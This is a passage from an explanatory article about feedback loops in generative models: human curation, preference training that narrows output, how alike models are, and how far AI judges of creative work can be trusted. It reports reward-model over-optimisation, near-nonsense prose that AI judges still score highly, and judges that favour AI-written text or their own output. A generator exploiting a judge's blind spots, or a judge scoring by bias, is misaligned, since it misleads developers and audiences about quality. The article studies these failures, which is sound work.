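Suppose half of the human songs are ballads and half are waltzes, and users choose among very many generated songs. The ballads then stop short of a takeover:

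| Human share of each training set | Where the ballads' share settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 25% | 82% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |

Under the formula, every style also keeps a share of at least $h$ times its share of the human works. With 10% human data, a style found in one human song in 1,000 can't fall below one song in 10,000, however much the pickers dislike it. A single training set might still miss it by chance, but it can return through the human works in the next round.

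In a third experiment, Ferbach's team mixed two-thirds real pictures with one-third generated ones, again picked by a reward based on the classifier's confidence. The ten subjects stayed roughly equally common, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. So a loop can make its output somewhat more appealing without losing much variety.

The share of human data needed to guarantee stability depends on the number of works per pick. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop stays within a fixed distance of the human works if $h$ is greater than $(K-1)/K$, which is 50% for pairs and 75% for groups of four. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that the loop settles on a single distribution under the same condition. Nobody has proved what happens below these thresholds. But as $K$ grows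 without bound, Zhao's team shows that any positive human share is enough, under mild conditions, if the human works include some with the highest reward. The thresholds may therefore reflect the method of proof more than the behavior of real generators.

### When people's tastes differ

Zhao, Fu and Pham also drop the assumption that everyone likes the same works. They add a random term, $\varepsilon(x)$, for how far one person's liking of a work departs from the shared reward. With very many works per pick, the loop converges to the works with the highest value of

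$$Q(x) = E\big[e^{\,r(x)+\varepsilon(x)}\big]$$

The exponential gives strong feelings so much weight that a passionate minority can outweigh a mildly pleased majority. A song that everyone rates at 1 has a $Q$ of 2.7. If a fifth of listeners rate another song at 3 and the rest rate it at 0, its $Q$ is 4.8, so it wins even though its average rating is only 0.6. The loop still ends with only the top-scoring works, and without human data, a small change in rewards can produce a different winner.

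Zhao and colleagues draw the random term separately for each work, as if a different listener had scored each song. In practice, one listener usually compares all the versions, which can change the outcome. Suppose 70% of listeners prefer ballads to waltzes by three points, and the other 30% prefer waltzes by the same margin. If each listener picks from two songs, ballads win 68% of the pairs with one of each and eventually take over completely. If each picks from four by the same rule, a waltz lover is more likely to find a waltz, and waltzes remain at about 7% of the output. With very many songs per pick, waltzes settle at about 28%, close to the share of listeners who prefer them.

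Offering more versions (Suno offers two) therefore speeds up the loss of a style that nobody prefers, but it can save one that a minority loves.

None of this helps people who take no part in choosing. Ferbach and colleagues note that Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a collection of rated AI pictures, comes with a warning that its raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They suspect a similar bias in JourneyDB. LAION used a reward model trained on the Simulacra ratings to select images for its Aesthetics datasets, so a small group's taste has already shaped much larger collections.

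### When two models train on each other's output

When a model trains on its own output, more human selection always brings it closer to its users' taste. *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, shows that this can fail when two models share their output.

The researchers trained two image generators on CIFAR-10 pictures, one for an imaginary audience that liked warm colours and one for an audience that liked cool colours. They used a measure of hue to represent both audiences' tastes. Half of each training set was real pictures and half was synthetic pictures picked to suit these tastes. The researchers then added 2,000 picked pictures to the warm model's 8,000 training pictures, which raised the picked share to 60%. The additions made the warm model's output warmer when no more than 30% of its synthetic pictures came from the cool model. With a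 larger share from the cool model, they made the output less warm, because many of them reflected the other audience's taste.

Selection can also backfire when people choose for a good quality. Listeners who choose songs with clear vocals may also be choosing sparse arrangements, because a voice stands out better in them. A second generator that trains on these songs might learn the sparseness more strongly than the clarity and pass it back to the first. In a simulation with 24 features, extra curation of one model helped both models when the link between the two models was weak. When the link was strong, it still helped the curated model but harmed the other.

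The team also took two small language models, one that summarised long articles and one that paraphrased short texts, and trained each only on the other's data. Each model's scores on its own task barely changed, but it improved on the kind of text the other normally handled. Similarly, a song generator could train on a rival's selected songs without getting better at what its own users ask for.

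Real data limits the damage here too. If both models train on enough of it, they stabilize, and their alignment differs from that of models trained only on real data by an amount at most proportional to the share of synthetic data.

### When tastes follow the output

People may come to like what they often hear, in which case the loop changes the taste that steers it. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, represent taste by a list of numbers, $w_t$, with one for each feature of a work. The reward is high when a work's features match $w_t$. After each round, taste moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards the average features of the new output, $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$:

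$$w_{t+1} = (1-a)\,w_t + a\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

The works people like best come to dominate when tastes are fixed, but when tastes shift toward the output, any kind of work with a large enough initial lead can dominate, and the audience ends up preferring it. High ratings at the end of such a loop would therefore not show that the generator's output matched the audience's original tastes.

Wei's team ran 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, each time generating 10,000 pictures and training on 5,000 selected from them. The share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% when the simulated audience initially preferred them, and the output drifted towards cats when it initially preferred cats. With 90% real pictures in each training set, the ten subjects kept roughly equal shares in both cases.

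This is weaker evidence about changing tastes than it may seem. The team set $a$ to 0.01, so after 20 rounds the audience's taste was still 82% of what it had been at the start. A fixed liking for aeroplanes would have produced much the same takeover, and Wei and colleagues report that varying $a$ mainly changed how fast preferences moved. The mathematical guarantee of stability doesn't cover the experiment. It allows for the worst possible case, so at the team's settings it would require a synthetic share below about one in ten billion. The experiment stayed stable with a share of 10%.

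A more practical result is about which real data to collect. The researchers treated four of the ten subjects as rare and expensive, and wanted each of the four to remain at least 8% of the output.

| Real data in each training set | Cost per round | Lowest share among the four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, all subjects equally | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| 80%, all subjects equally | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| 33%, chosen to protect the four | 44,043 | 8.4% |

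The targeted collection met the goal for a third less than the larger, evenly divided one. A music company that wanted to preserve accordion music could license more accordion recordings instead of a bigger general catalogue, but it would have to know in advance which styles needed protection.

### Why preference training narrows output without a loop

A single round of preference training can narrow the range of a generator's output, because each work is scored separately. The thousandth piano ballad gets the same reward as the first, and a waltz gets no extra reward for being different.

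A weak penalty also exaggerates majorities. If 60% of people prefer song A to an equally common song B, the reward model scores A 0.41 points higher. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the exact solution then produces A about 58 times as often as B, or 98% of the times it produces either song. The generator rarely produces the song that 40% of people preferred, even though the reward model is accurate.

Raters' habits make the narrowing worse. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the people who compare texts for preference training systematically favour familiar ones. They call this typicality bias, link it to established findings in cognitive psychology and argue that it is a major cause of narrow output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that, even when two answers are matched for correctness, raters tend to prefer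 the one that a model without preference training would be more likely to write.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the measured reward is a work's real quality, $q(x)$, plus a bonus for familiarity of strength $b$, so that $r(x) = q(x) + b\log p_{ref}(x)$. Preference training then gives

$$p^*(x) \propto p_{ref}(x)^{\,1+b/\beta}\; e^{q(x)/\beta}$$

If $b$ equals $\beta$, the original probabilities are squared. For equally good works, that has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. Collecting more ratings won't remove the bias, because it only measures the same preference more precisely.

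Other parts of a model's final training also contribute. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) studies the names that models overuse, such as Elara in stories by Google's Gemma models and Elias in those by several others. It cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data from its later training. The model learned this habit by imitation, without needing preference training. The paper also cites a study by Liu in which variety survived training on example answers but fell during preference training. Afterwards, for 40 to 79% of the test questions, all the answers had the same meaning. However, the questions came from a test of truthfulness, where agreement is often good.

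The stage that narrows outputs most differs between model families, and some models are more varied than the data they are meant to match. But the narrowing can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts asked models to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of the calls returned the same option, although the models could correctly describe an even distribution. For some prompts, the favoured option's raw score was more than 14 points higher than its rival's, making that option over a million times as likely. At a temperature of 2, it would still be about 1,100 times as likely.

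### How alike different models are

If all models had the same habits, switching between them would do little to restore variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested for such shared habits using 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, then converted the answers to vectors to score how similar any two were. Answers with the same meaning score close to 1.

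A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models' answers to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same sentence when asked for a slogan for a self-help page, and most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

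Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the sameness. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score as much more similar than unrelated texts do. A fairer baseline is the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Using the original data, Schaeffer's team found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20 to 32% of them exceed 0.8. In the Hivemind study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. By this measure the models are still unusually alike, but their answers exceed 0.8 about two or three times as often as the baseline, a much smaller gap than the comparison with unrelated texts suggests.

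The finding that models use similar metaphors for time held up. Rivers appeared in 90% of the original answers that Schaeffer's team re-examined, and in 81% of 750 new answers from 15 more recent models. However, time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics the team tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither study measured how often people do so today. Schaeffer's team tried to in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the "human" answers it had paid for came from language models.

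The evidence for stories is better on this point because Thennal and Hatzel compared models with human writers and found the models' stories much more alike. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data and synthetic text as possible causes of the resemblance between models, but developers publish too little for researchers to test this.

The Hivemind study also gathered 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less closely when people disagreed with each other or when the answers were about equally good. The models often gave clearly different scores to answers that people liked equally. Preference training based on these scores would then favour one of those answers even though people liked the others just as much.

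### Ways to restore variety

Some remedies need only a change to the prompt. Zhang's team proposes verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers with a probability for each and then draws one at random. This relies on the model's ability to describe a range of answers that it wouldn't otherwise produce. But asking for many answers at once, without probabilities, may work just as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested both methods with up to 100 answers to simple questions. With GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling covered 87%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

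Another method, Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought*, supplies the randomness that models lack by prompting them to write a random string of characters and derive their choice from it. The company reports that this brings some models close to true random sampling and beats other methods on a test of novelty.

Schaeffer's team tried five rewordings of its request for a metaphor. The strongest described the model as a poet known for startling images. Among the answers whose main idea could be identified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, and the wording became far more varied. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The team didn't assess the quality of the new metaphors.

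Developers can also change how they train the model. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a method that trains a model to answer differently depending on a special marker in the prompt and rewards it for both quality and variety. Users wouldn't need to learn any tricks, but only the developer can make this change.

### Work that people dislike at first

Human selection preserves average appeal well. It also removes many of the faults that build up in an unfiltered loop, since few people would keep a picture covered in cross-hatching or an article about church towers that drifts into discussing jackrabbits. It protects styles that only a few people love much less, particularly when people choose between only two versions, and it gives the least protection to work that takes time to appreciate.

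A listener's pick records a first reaction, which may later change. Suppose waltzes make up 10% of a generator's songs and listeners initially rate them one point below everything else. If each pick is made from a very large number of songs, five rounds of picking and retraining reduce the waltzes' share to 0.07%. Even if listeners would have come to love waltzes by then, a new batch of 1,000 songs has a 47% chance of containing none. If human-made music made up 10% of every training set, and waltzes made up 10% of that music, their share couldn't fall below 1%. A batch of 1,000 songs would then contain about ten waltzes, so listeners could still pick them if their tastes changed.

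## What AI judges reward in creative work

A person can compare two versions of "Night Ferry" in a few minutes, but no developer can pay people to compare a million songs. Developers therefore leave much of the rating to reward models and AI judges (general-purpose models prompted to give a verdict). Both are cheap. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used two AI judges to score the quality of 2,000 chatbot answers for about 78 dollars, and estimated that human raters would have cost 5,000 to 7,500 dollars.

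A generator trained on an AI judge's scores learns to make whatever raises them. If the scores only roughly match people's taste, they can keep rising while people notice no improvement or like the work less.

### Where software replaces human raters

Training needs the most ratings. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to advise writers on their stories. They started with 1,920 pieces of AI feedback that people had already rated, and fitted three reward models to those ratings. One estimates whether the feedback finds the story's biggest problem, another whether it is specific to that story, and the third whether following it would improve the story. The model in training then wrote eight pieces of feedback on each story. The reward $R_i$ for each piece is the average of its three scores,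 and the standard form of the method compares it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

Training makes feedback with a positive $A_i$ more likely and feedback with a negative one less likely. One pass over the 908 training stories produces 7,264 new pieces of feedback without anyone having to read them.

AI judges also rank finished models. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LitBench* that the well-known writing benchmarks WritingBench and EQ-Bench Creative Writing assume their AI judges are reliable. A developer who tunes a model to rank higher on such a benchmark is tuning it to the judge's taste.

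Other developers use scores to select training data. LAION, for example, chose pictures for its Aesthetics datasets using a scorer trained on a small group's ratings. Scores can also be used to predict how popular a work will be before any audience has seen it.

### How often judges agree with readers

Fein's team tested judges on stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post short fiction in response to a prompt and readers vote for what they like. The test has 2,480 pairs of stories, and a judge gets a pair right by picking the story with more votes. The team filtered the pairs so that the votes would better reflect which story readers preferred. Both stories needed at least ten votes, and the loser had to trail by at least a quarter of the winner's total. The winner also had to be the later post, so that its lead didn't come from having more time to collect votes. Longer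 stories had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on 43,827 earlier pairs | 78% |
| The same kind of training, with written reasoning before the verdict | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained for the task | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
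| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |
| Tossing a coin | 50% |

Newer models have replaced all the untrained judges in the table and may do better. The best trained model had only 8 billion parameters, so learning from this forum's votes mattered more than size. Careful selection of pairs mattered more than quantity. A small reward model levelled off at 65% when trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without controlling for when the stories were posted. With about a million pairs that were controlled for posting time but not for length, it levelled off at 70% and usually chose the longer story.

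Written reasoning made the trained judges worse, although it helps models with mathematics and programming. *What is Good?* (2026), a study of one model's reasoning about literary quality, similarly found that the model wrote 25% more when it classified a text wrongly. The model apparently detected hard cases, but more analysis didn't resolve them.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

Some of the missing 22% may be noise in the votes. The test allows a pair of stories whose votes split 14 to 10. If readers liked both stories equally and voted at random, 24 votes would split at least that unevenly 54% of the time, and no judge could predict which story would win.

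The votes also reflect the taste of one forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a clever twist or a surprising joke, while losers tended to be dry or confusing. In an automated analysis, stories with characters' inner thoughts, witty dialogue or references to themselves tended to get more votes. Stories that explained an invented world at length tended to get fewer, so someone who reads fantasy for its invented worlds would want a different judge.

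A judge fitted to the forum also does not work well elsewhere. The team tested its best reward model on five public sets of comparisons, most of which involve edited drafts by language models. The model agreed with the preferred version 67% of the time on one set and between 47% and 54% of the time on the other four, which is close to guessing.

An average over pairs can also hide a consistent failure. Suppose stories in an unusual form win 20% of the pairs. A judge that always votes against them but gets 97.5% of the other pairs right scores 78%, the same as a judge whose mistakes are scattered at random. In a training loop, only the first judge would eliminate the unusual form.

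A judge counts as correct if it picks the story that 60% of readers prefer, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that every reader agreed. *Artificial Hivemind* also found that reward models are less accurate when people disagree.

### When higher scores stop meaning better work

An imperfect score can still be a useful guide for a while. Over-optimisation begins when a developer pushes the score so far that the quality it was meant to measure stops rising or starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the best-known description in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying people for every measurement, they used a large reward model in place of human judgement and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

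The smaller models' scores kept rising. The true score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the distance between the optimised model's distribution and the original one, the same distance that preference training penalises. The true gain follows one of two curves, depending on whether the developer picks the best of $n$ outputs or retrains the model by reinforcement learning (RL):

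$$R_{best}(d) = d\,(u - v\,d), \qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(u - v\ln d)$$

Here $u$ measures how informative the score is at the start, and $v$ measures how quickly it becomes misleading. Each method has its own values of $u$ and $v$. When a developer picks the best of $n$ outputs, $d^2 = \ln n - (n-1)/n$. The table shows the first curve for the made-up values $u = 1$ and $v = 0.2$.

| Outputs per pick | $d$ | True gain in quality |
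|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 (the peak) |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The fall happens because picking the top-scoring output can reward the reward model's errors. That output may be excellent, or the reward model may overrate it, and a larger batch is more likely to contain a badly overrated one. Gao's team found that larger reward models, and more data to train them on, gave higher peaks.

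The LitBench reward model seemed much less useful for choosing among AI-written stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. When 46 people compared these pairs, with 10 to 13 judging each pair, they chose the story the model had ranked higher 56.4% of the time. In the formula behind reward models, that rate corresponds to a score difference of about a quarter of a point between the best and worst of 64 stories.

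This doesn't prove over-optimisation, because the experiment didn't test whether quality fell with larger batches. Stories that one model writes for the same prompt are also very similar, so readers may have had little reason to prefer one over the other. But a developer who knew only the 78% figure would expect far more from this reward model than it delivered on machine-made stories, which are what it would score in a training loop.

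One of the two TuneJury music generators got worse on other measures as its reward rose, which puts it closer to the falling part of the curve. It started with a higher reward than the other generator, so it may have had less room to improve before the score became misleading. The side effect was different in Ferbach's experiment with pictures, where rewarding a classifier's confidence made the mix of subjects more uneven.

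### Full marks for AI stories

An AI judge's scores can also be too generous to be useful as a guide. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 human stories from the same Reddit forum and 100 stories by five language models. People and an AI judge rated each story on creativity and ten related qualities, with 5 as the top score, without being told who or what had written it.

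| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | AI judge, human stories | AI judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

People rated the two groups of stories about equally. The AI stories had a statistically clear lead only in authenticity and elaboration, although the study could have missed gaps smaller than about a quarter of a point. The AI judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. On six of them, including creativity and originality, it gave every AI story a perfect 5.

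Those perfect scores would make the judge useless for training a story generator. If eight stories all score 5, each score equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. A developer would have to ask the judge for finer scores or a choice between two stories.

The judge also ranked the human stories differently from people. Tutone and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Leaving ties aside, 0.23 means that the judge and the people put about 62% of pairs in the same order. For surprise, the two rankings were almost unrelated.

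One reason may be that the judge's creativity ratings reflect different qualities from people's. People's ratings correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise and value, among other qualities, while the judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and had no link to surprise. The team also calculated how predictable each story was to the judge model, which tended to rate more predictable stories as more original and novel. People also slightly favoured predictable stories, perhaps because they read more smoothly. Still, a training loop that used this judge to reward originality would tend to produce familiar writing.

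### High scores for near-nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, looked for bad writing that an AI judge would praise. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report published by The Star, describes his tests of OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. He started with three deliberately plain sentences in which a man walks along a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He asked the models many times to rate each version's literary quality out of 10.

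At the extreme, the text contained phrases like "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". The models consistently rated such near-nonsense above plainer writing, even with their reasoning features switched on. The problem is that the scores stayed high after the sentences stopped making sense. Outscoring the base text would mean little by itself, because that text was three flat sentences about a man in the rain and was easy to improve on.

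*What is Good?* suggests how this could happen. The model in that study gave clear, accurate news writing 6 out of 10 and literary writing that took stylistic risks 9 or 10. Its scores seemed to reward signs of deliberate choice more than the absence of mistakes. This is a reasonable rule for published writers, because those who take risks with language are often skilled, but Heilig's phrases have the signs of risk-taking without the skill.

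LitBench couldn't have revealed this weakness, since both stories in every pair had pleased at least ten human readers. But a generator could find it during training without a researcher inventing the nonsense, because it tries many thousands of phrasings and keeps moving towards those with higher scores. Heilig warns that, because companies use models to judge other models during development, such preferences could pass from one version to the next.

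He also noticed that GPT began to label some of his phrases a "literary experiment" after he published a similar experiment in August 2025. He suspects that someone at OpenAI modified the chatbot to recognise them. If so, the change covered only particular phrases, because he still found the general weakness in later versions.

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved, agrees that such text can make a model's judgement fail but doubts that people are very different. He argues that almost every form of intelligence has blind spots. People do sometimes praise writing they can't follow, but different readers are fooled by different things, and a generator's output can't be shown to them millions of times during training. Shevlin worries about processes with little human oversight, such as journals' use of language models to review submissions.

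### Do models favour their own writing?

An AI judge that gives AI stories high marks may be favouring its own output, or it may favour text written by any AI model. A developer could solve the first problem by using a judge from another company, but this wouldn't help much with the second.

Laurito and colleagues (2025) took 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film plots, gave each a description by a person and one by each of five models, and had the same models choose between the human and AI versions. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, recalculated the results from the 21,828 valid choices. Each model picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time.

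Żatuchin then estimated how much extra support each model gave its own text. If $y_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which model $j$ chose model $i$'s text over the human text, then

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

The average share is $\mu$, and $a_i$ measures how attractive model $i$'s writing is to all the judges. The term $b_j$ measures how strongly judge $j$ leans towards AI text in general, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The own-model premium, $\gamma$, applies only when a model judges its own work. If GPT-4 picks its own descriptions nine times in ten and the other four models pick GPT-4's descriptions just as often, $\gamma$ is zero.

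| Material | Judging own text | Judging other models' text | Own-model premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 78.8% | 77.5% | 1.3 points |
| Scientific abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 points |
| Film plots | 67.4% | 62.0% | 5.4 points |

None of the three premiums is distinguishable from zero. Together they average 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design would almost certainly have detected a combined premium of 5 points but could have missed one of 3. The gap between the models and the human judges on GPT-4's product descriptions was 41 to 59 points, so in this experiment the models' shared taste was at least ten times as large as any favouritism towards a model's own text.

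These descriptions are closer to advertising copy than to fiction, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on planning stories. Each model repeatedly picked 20 story elements, such as events or characters, from a list of 200. All ten then rated the selections for originality, coherence and other qualities. The elements were already written, so no model could recognise its own prose style.

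On average, AI judges rated their own selections only 0.003 points higher than others' on a seven-point scale, after Chae and colleagues allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. Before these adjustments, several models seemed to favour themselves. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.1 points above the others and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.9 points higher, though Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.7 points lower. Nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly, so those selections may simply have been good.

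Other studies do find self-preference. Yang and colleagues found that some of the strongest models favoured their own answers to general questions over others that two separate AI judges had scored as equally good. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, which Żatuchin also reanalysed, models chose between passages they could use to answer a question and favoured their own by 15 points. A model's own passage is likely to match the answer it would give anyway, so agreement with the content may explain the choice better than a preference for the style. The bias seems to be stronger for factual answers than for creative work, although Chae's is the only one of these studies that tested creative choices directly.

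The shared taste may come from familiarity. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that AI judges give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Models trained on much of the same material would be predictable to each other too. The research on preference training showed that human raters have a similar bias towards familiar text, so a judge trained on their choices could learn that bias in addition to its own.

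### How a label changes the verdict

The preference for AI text can disappear or reverse when the judge sees an authorship label. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They chose 30 of the styles in English translation, including a sonnet and a version in Cockney, and had GPT-4 rewrite the plain story in each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose whether the translated original or GPT-4's version better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw swapped labels.

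| Labels | People choosing the AI passage | Models choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped, so the AI passage appears human | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Haverals and Martin found that people and AI models both valued a passage more when it was labelled as human-written. Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. Evaluators also praised a feature under one label and criticised the same feature under the other.

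The effect doesn't seem to depend on the label naming a famous author, Queneau. It was about as large with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when the label described the AI as award-winning. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the labels still moved their choices by 26 points. Haverals and Martin think the models learned this prejudice from human writing and from the human preferences used to train them.

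Without labels, the models had no preference for GPT-4's passages, whereas the judge in Tutone's study strongly favoured AI stories. The first study compared GPT-4 with Queneau, a master of style, on a task that involved matching a style. In Tutone's study, the human stories came from an internet forum and the judge rated the stories' quality. A preference for AI text may show up more clearly when the human writing is weaker or the question is vaguer.

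A model can favour AI writing when it sees only the text and still mark it down when it sees a label, because the two effects add up. Let $s$ be the advantage that the AI text gets from its wording and $\ell$ the advantage that a text gets from appearing human. The chance that the judge picks the AI text is then

$$\sigma(s)\ \text{without labels},\qquad \sigma(s-\ell)\ \text{with true labels},\qquad \sigma(s+\ell)\ \text{with swapped labels}$$

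The function $\sigma$ is the one that turns a lead in reward into a probability. The models' choices in the Queneau experiment imply an $\ell$ of about 0.72. If the label had the same effect on other judges, their choices would change like this:

| Picks the AI text without labels | With true labels | With swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 60% | 42% | 75% |
| 77% | 62% | 87% |

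A judge with a mild preference for AI text would therefore favour human text if both were correctly labelled, while a judge with a strong preference would still choose AI text most of the time. In a training loop, the same judge may favour machine-made stories when they are unlabelled but could favour human ones if each file came with a record of its origin. A writer who declares the use of AI could then lose to one who uses it without saying so.

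Labels can also create the favouritism that Chae and colleagues did not find without them. In a second experiment, they told each judge that a selection of story elements was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". They used pairs of selections that the judge had previously rated about equal, and half of the labels were false. All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own, by an average of about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. The true source of the selection made no difference. Compared with unlabelled scores, the label "your own" raised ratings and "another language model" lowered them.

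### Making the judges more reliable

Hiding the author's identity removes the effect of labels and takes no extra effort. It doesn't remove the preference for AI text, because the judge in Tutone's study showed that preference without knowing who had written the stories. But a diary or a protest song may mean less to people if nobody lived through what it describes, and a judge that sees only the words can't take that into account.

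Showing an AI judge each pair of texts in both orders takes little extra effort and helps check whether the order affects its choice. In the runs where Żatuchin could check, the order decided a median of 40% of the choices. One model chose the first text 92% of the time on one set, and another chose the second text 89% of the time. Fein's team averaged the results from both orders. Stahl and colleagues counted a judge's preference only if it was the same in both orders.

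In Yang's tests of 20 models, having judges score separate qualities instead of giving an overall verdict reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. But those tests used general questions, with qualities such as accuracy and logic. Tutone's judge also scored 11 separate qualities, and it still gave the AI stories perfect scores on six. Scoring qualities separately may reduce a judge's preference for its own output without changing its preference for AI writing in general.

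Another option is to rewrite both texts in the same style. Żatuchin cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which this cut self-preference by a third to a half. The method makes sense for comparing factual answers, but rewriting a poem this way would erase much of what the judge is supposed to assess.

A panel of different models is a popular remedy, and its value depends on how similar the members' mistakes are. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma_e^2$ and any two judges' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error in the average of $m$ judges has variance

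$$\sigma_e^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

If three AI judges make unrelated errors, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to a third of a single judge's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging cuts it only to 73%, and no number of judges could bring it below 60%. Nobody knows the correlation for poems or songs, but AI judges' shared liking for GPT-4's product descriptions suggests that it could be high. Stahl and colleagues tested a panel of AI judges and their own trained reward models against new human ratings of story feedback. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.38 for the panel and 0.43 for the reward models. Even the higher correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the human ratings.

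Training a judge on better human evidence is a more direct solution. LitBench's gain from 73% to 78% is one measure of what readers' votes can add. Experts' edits are another source of evidence. Chakrabarty and colleagues, whose work Fein's team describes, had experienced writers revise AI drafts. Each edit shows what an expert thought was wrong, while a vote records only which whole story readers liked more. The LitBench reward model scored near chance on most of Chakrabarty's comparisons, which suggests that edits contain information that votes lack. But a judge trained on edits would learn the taste of a small group of professionals, which may differ from the audience's. Haverals and Martin cite a study in which ordinary readers preferred AI poems to those of acclaimed poets when they didn't know who had written them.

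People can also check the judge's work. A judge that agrees with people 56% of the time, like LitBench's reward model on AI stories, is hard to tell from a coin toss in a small sample. Detecting the difference with 80% reliability takes about 480 independent human verdicts. Fein's team collected about that many with 46 people, and a company that scores millions of works can afford to do the same. The choice of works to check matters as much as the number. Over-optimisation affects the highest-scoring works first, so a random sample could easily miss it. People also need to see some of the works that the judge rejected, because otherwise no reader would see a good story that was wrongly given a low score.

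## What happens when models pass works to one another

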